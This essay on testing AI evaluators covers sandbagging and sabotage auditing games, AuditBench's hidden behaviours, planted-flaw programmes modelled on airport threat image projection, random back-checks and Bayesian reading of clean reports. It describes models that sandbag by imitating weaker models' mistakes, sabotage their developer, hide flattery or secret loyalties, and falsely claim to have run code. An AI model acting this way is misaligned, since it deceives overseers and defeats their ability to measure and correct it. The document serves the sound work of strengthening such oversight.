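In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the AI Security Institute adapted the game to sandbagging and added models that did not sandbag, so that it could also observe false alarms. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on at least one test. The other three did not, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

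The blue team, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and look for signs of deception in their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

| | Without training the models | After training them |
|---|---|---|
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
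| Sound models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. After the first phase, the blue team was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team was also 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a small public model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team had the original for comparison, but the rules forbade it from trying to identify where each model came from.

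The sandbagging models had learned to make the mistakes of a weaker model, so their failures looked genuine. Training them on a single correct example of a task restored their full performance on that task. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The blue team also ran out of time before trying it on the only task where the second sandbagger underperformed. For an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do, removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it.

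Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and a few models aren't enough to estimate a detection rate reliably. Their red team was also trying to win, so the game imitates a dishonest developer better than it imitates a flaw that arises by accident.

Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's alignment audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. An AI agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

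Without Bowman, the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it summarized individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report and average scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An evaluator who reads only the summary of an automated test could miss a flaw that the test found.

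#### Games that can be repeated

AI agents can play the same game as often as researchers like because they start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. Another agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review its many suspicious transcripts.

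*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model being tested. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. One tool that altered the tested model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

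These percentages are generous because the agent had ten guesses per run and every model had something to find, so false alarms were not penalized.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a score of 58% partly reflects their choice of method. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the agent with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the model had learned from example conversations, the same tool helped much less, and after the strongest training against confessing, it hardly helped at all.

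Sometimes a planted behaviour doesn't show clearly enough to use in a test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to use smaller versions of the AuditBench models. They first checked whether each model clearly showed its planted behaviour, and only 7 of 13 did. If an auditor had found nothing in the other six, it would have been unfair to count all six as misses.

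### Fake bombs at airports

Airport screeners have a similar problem to evaluators who read thousands of harmless transcripts, because real bombs are extremely rare and people tend to miss rare things. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. According to the US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection*, this keeps its officers attentive and lets the agency measure their performance and adjust their training.

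Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, so the accuracy of those scores matters. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 fake threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when scores affect someone's job, required 357 fake threats per screener in the first six months and 728 in the last six. The number rose because average scores had increased to about 90%, leaving little room to distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

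Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the smuggler. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. The scores on fakes were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how well screeners caught real items.

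This may be partly because some of the fakes are unconvincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked wrongly placed or because no terrorist would have left it there, for example a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. If screeners learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons, their scores can rise even as they get worse at finding real weapons.

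Screeners may also relax after finding a fake threat and assume the rest of the bag is safe. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners had to examine the image again without the fake.

### Planting flaws for AI evaluators

An AI evaluation offers several places to hide a test. Each tests a different part of the evaluator's work:

| What to plant | What it tests | How often |
|---|---|---|
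| Transcripts of bad behaviour among the real ones | Whether readers stay attentive | About 3% of the transcripts each person reads |
| A missing failed test or a changed figure in a copy of the risk report | Whether anyone compares the report with the records | One or two per review |
| A version of the model with a trained-in flaw | Whether the evaluator can make a flaw appear and recognise it | A few a year, mixed with sound versions |

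Planted transcripts are the closest equivalent to airport screening and take by far the least effort. A planted model tests much more of the evaluation, but takes days or weeks of the evaluator's time.

#### Who plants the flaws, and who knows

The developer usually has to train the flawed models because it holds the weights, but it shouldn't choose the flaws. It could give models with obvious flaws to an evaluator it likes and models with nearly invisible ones to an evaluator that has caused trouble. An outside referee, such as a government institute, should choose the flaws from a large confidential collection. A few people at the developer who have no part in release decisions can then train the models and show the referee that each flaw appears as often as intended.

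Evaluators should agree to the programme in their contract, but they should not know when they are being tested. The developer gives every model a neutral name and doesn't tell the staff who answer the evaluator's questions which models have planted flaws, since staff who knew could give it away by their manner. The tests are harder to hide from embedded evaluators, who might come across the training records of a planted model. For them, the referee can rely more on transcripts and documents, or have the model trained on a separate system.

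The evaluator writes its report as usual and submits it to the referee as final. The referee reveals the planted flaws only after that, and removes them from the version that goes to the developer's managers or the public. If the referee revealed them earlier, the test would show whether the evaluator found a flaw but not whether it was willing to report it. Managers might delay a release over a flaw that the real model doesn't have if the planted flaws were never revealed.

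The referee should also tell the evaluator to go back over anything it stopped examining after finding the planted flaw. Because a model trained to sabotage its developer can do real damage, the developer has to keep it isolated and delete it afterwards.

#### How many flaws

Suppose an evaluator catches 6 of 20 planted flaws. The best estimate of its detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If it caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

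Proving that an evaluator is good takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of a certain kind of flaw, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted examples. To show with the same confidence that its false alarm rate is no higher than 5%, it would have to examine 59 sound models without raising an alarm.

No one will run 88 four-week evaluations to obtain these two numbers. AI auditing agents can play hundreds of games, so large samples are realistic for the automated part of an evaluation. For human teams, the referee can combine results from several evaluators over a few years. The combined results give a fair idea of how well the field performs, but less information about any one organisation.

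Transcripts fall somewhere in between. A person who reads 500 transcripts in each evaluation, with 2.9% of them planted (the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied), sees about 15 planted transcripts each time. Reaching 100 would take about seven evaluations. Until then, the scores justify talking to a reader who seems to be struggling, but not dismissing them.

#### Scoring

The referee has to decide beforehand what counts as finding a flaw. In the AI Security Institute's game, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each sound model. For each model it accused, it also had to submit evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. Rules like these prevent an evaluator from winning with a long list of vague suspicions.

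The referee should also record why the evaluator missed each flaw. In an invented example, the developer's access rules make 4 of 20 planted flaws impossible to see. The evaluator finds 7 of the other 16, then leaves one of those out of its report because it isn't sure enough. These results give estimates of the first three factors in the formula for constraint:

16/20 × 7/16 × 6/7 = 6/20

The evaluator scored 30% overall. It failed to find nine flaws that were visible to it, so more time, different methods or a different evaluator would probably help most. Better access would help with four other flaws, and more willingness to report would help with one.

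### Evaluators who find only planted flaws

Once an evaluator's reputation depends on finding planted flaws, it has a reason to get good at finding planted flaws in particular. It may learn the traces that a particular training method leaves, or concentrate on the kinds of behaviour that referees tend to plant. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem with its investigator agent, which it developed and tested on the same hidden-objective game. AuditBench is useful for practice and research, but it works poorly as a secret test because it is public.

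Planted flaws can also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning about it, so there was no suspicious reasoning to read. Outside the experiment, a sandbagging model might have to reason about when to underperform, which could expose it. It might also resist attempts to restore its full performance, which their models did not do.

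Flaws that nobody planted can make the tests more realistic. Kane and colleagues studied two in publicly available models. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Developers have many more examples in their own archives. Anthropic, for instance, could take the early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo advised against deploying, mix it with later versions, and ask evaluators who don't know its history to assess them all. Archived flaws that the developer never published would work best, since evaluators may have read about the others.

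The two natural flaws also let Kane and colleagues test a new way of finding hidden behaviour. They trained a small part of a model on examples of the behaviour they suspected. A model that already had the behaviour tended to show it after less training than one that didn't. For example, after training just 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen claimed to have run code 64% as strongly as after full training, but showed no sign of two other bad behaviours it was being taught. The auditor has to guess what the behaviour might be, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

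The referee should keep introducing kinds of flaw that evaluators haven't practised on, and score results on those separately. If an evaluator improves only on the familiar kinds, it has probably learned what to expect from the test. Staff at the European airport replaced at least 10% of the fake threats each year, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether rising scores came from greater skill or from familiarity with the images.

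Flaws found after a release provide a further check on the evaluator, based on a small number of real cases. Six months after each release, the referee can list the serious problems that users, researchers or the developer have found since, and check which of them the evaluator had enough access to find.

### Checking a random sample again

A back-check covers real cases, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to invent realistic flaws. As in Gujarat, the evaluator shouldn't know beforehand which part of its work will be checked. After the evaluator submits its results, the referee draws a random sample of the cases and gives it to a second team that hasn't seen the evaluator's conclusions.

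Suppose an evaluator reads 2,010 transcripts, marks 10 as seriously concerning and passes the other 2,000. A second team rereads a random 300 of those 2,000 and finds 3 that the evaluator should have marked. That 1% rate suggests that the evaluator missed about 20 in total and caught only 10 of about 30. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 4 to 58, so the evaluator may have caught anywhere from 15% to 71% of the concerning transcripts.

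This calculation assumes that the second team notices everything. If both teams miss the same problems, the back-check makes the evaluator look better than it is. Planted transcripts should therefore go to the second team as well, because the referee already knows which flaws they contain.

The second team should reread transcripts and rerun some tests, but disagreements in the two have different likely causes. When two people read the same transcript differently, one of them has probably made a mistake or the instructions are unclear. A rerun may give a different result just because the model doesn't behave identically on every attempt, so the teams need to agree beforehand how much variation to expect.

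A second review can be useful even if its sample isn't random. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR (2026) knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and concluded that there might be more like it. Because METR hadn't drawn a random sample, it couldn't estimate how much more.

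Even a small number of back-checks may improve the work that nobody checks. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish papers. Without audits, the laboratories cut corners until false results were as common as the simulation allowed in nearly every run. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of runs, mainly because laboratories tried harder after an audit of their own work or that of a laboratory they had ties to. But the simulation assumes this reaction, so it isn't evidence that real laboratories respond to audits this way.

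### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make readers less worried about a model, but how much less depends on what the evaluator would have reported if the model had been flawed. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(flaw | clean report) = P(flaw) × (1 − d) / [P(flaw) × (1 − d) + (1 − P(flaw)) × (1 − f)]

Here d is the chance that the evaluator would see, find and report a serious flaw, f is its false alarm rate, and P(flaw) is the chance of such a flaw before the evaluation. In the invented example that introduced the formula for constraint, d is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.168. The developer's response doesn't matter here because it comes after the report.

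With a 10% chance of a serious flaw beforehand and a 5% false alarm rate, the results are:

| Chance that the evaluator would report a flaw (d) | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.168 | 8.9% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 67% |

A clean report from the weakest evaluator lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8.9%, which would hardly justify changing any decision. A second clean report from an equally weak but independent evaluator would lower it only to 7.9%, and the reduction would be smaller if both evaluators missed the same things. A clean report from the best evaluator lowers it to 1.2%.

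By contrast, an adverse finding from even the weakest evaluator nearly triples the chance of a flaw, because that evaluator is more than three times as likely to object to a flawed model as to a sound one. A weak evaluator can therefore be useful for raising concerns, as long as nobody treats its clean reports as reassurance. In the first phase of the AI Security Institute's game, the blue team did worse than this evaluator, flagging one of the two sandbaggers and all three sound models.

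Readers can estimate d from the share of planted flaws the evaluator catches. If it caught 6 of 20, the interval for d would run from 12% to 54%, and a clean report would leave a 5.1% to 9.3% chance of a flaw. Without such a test, readers have to guess d from what the evaluator could access, how long it had and what it was free to publish. They should guess low when the report omits those details.

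Because d can be high for one danger and close to zero for another, readers should do the calculation separately for each.

### Signs that a programme is becoming a formality

Evaluations can begin as a real check and gradually lose their force, as staff leave, deadlines tighten and everyone gets used to clean reports. Five records can help an outsider notice, although each can also mislead:

| What to track | Possible sign of drift | Why it can mislead |
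|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings, by severity | A long run with none | Models may have improved, or the evaluator may add trivial findings to look tough |
| Actions that the developer hadn't already planned | Fewer of them, or only changes of wording | The developer may accept easy findings and reject important ones |
| Hours worked and transcripts read by a person | A fall while the models become harder to test | Better tools can save time, and long hours can be careless ones |
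| Requests for access or time that the developer refused | More refusals | A fall may mean that the evaluator has stopped asking |
| Disagreement in back-checks | A rise, or almost none for years | Tests vary by chance, and two teams can make the same mistakes |

A long run of clean reports is easy to overinterpret in either direction. If 10% of an evaluator's reports contained an adverse finding on average, the chance of none in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So 30 clean reports are still consistent with a true adverse-finding rate of nearly 10%. The share of models with serious flaws could be much higher, because an evaluator can miss flaws. For an evaluator with a d of 0.168, and ignoring false alarms, the same 30 reports would be consistent with serious flaws in more than half of the models.

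A long run of clean reports is more suspicious when an evaluator is prone to false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, an evaluator would have about a 79% chance of reporting at least one problem in 30 evaluations, even if every model were sound. If it has reported none, it may be unusually accurate, or it may be withholding doubtful findings. Its draft reports and its results on planted flaws can help show which.

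Like ICML's hidden text, counts of hours and transcripts don't measure how carefully anyone worked. They are most useful when someone compares them with the size of the job. If each task takes an evaluator twice as long and its total hours stay the same, it is doing half as many tasks.

A report that counts refusals should also count requests. Suppose an evaluator makes 40 requests in its first year and the developer refuses 10. The next year it makes 12 and the developer refuses one. The refusal rate has fallen from 25% to 8%, which looks like better cooperation, but the number of requests granted has also fallen, from 30 to 11. The evaluator may have needed less or learned not to ask. The people who made the requests will usually know which, so the referee should ask them without the developer present.

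Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should publish these records every year, along with the planted-flaw results. A change in a record should prompt questions rather than an automatic penalty, because people will find ways to meet any measure that becomes a target. The most worrying case is an evaluator that does well on planted flaws but has found nothing wrong with a real model for years. The models may be sound, or the planted flaws may be too easy to find. The referee can find out by giving the evaluator an old checkpoint with a serious flaw that the developer found but never made public.
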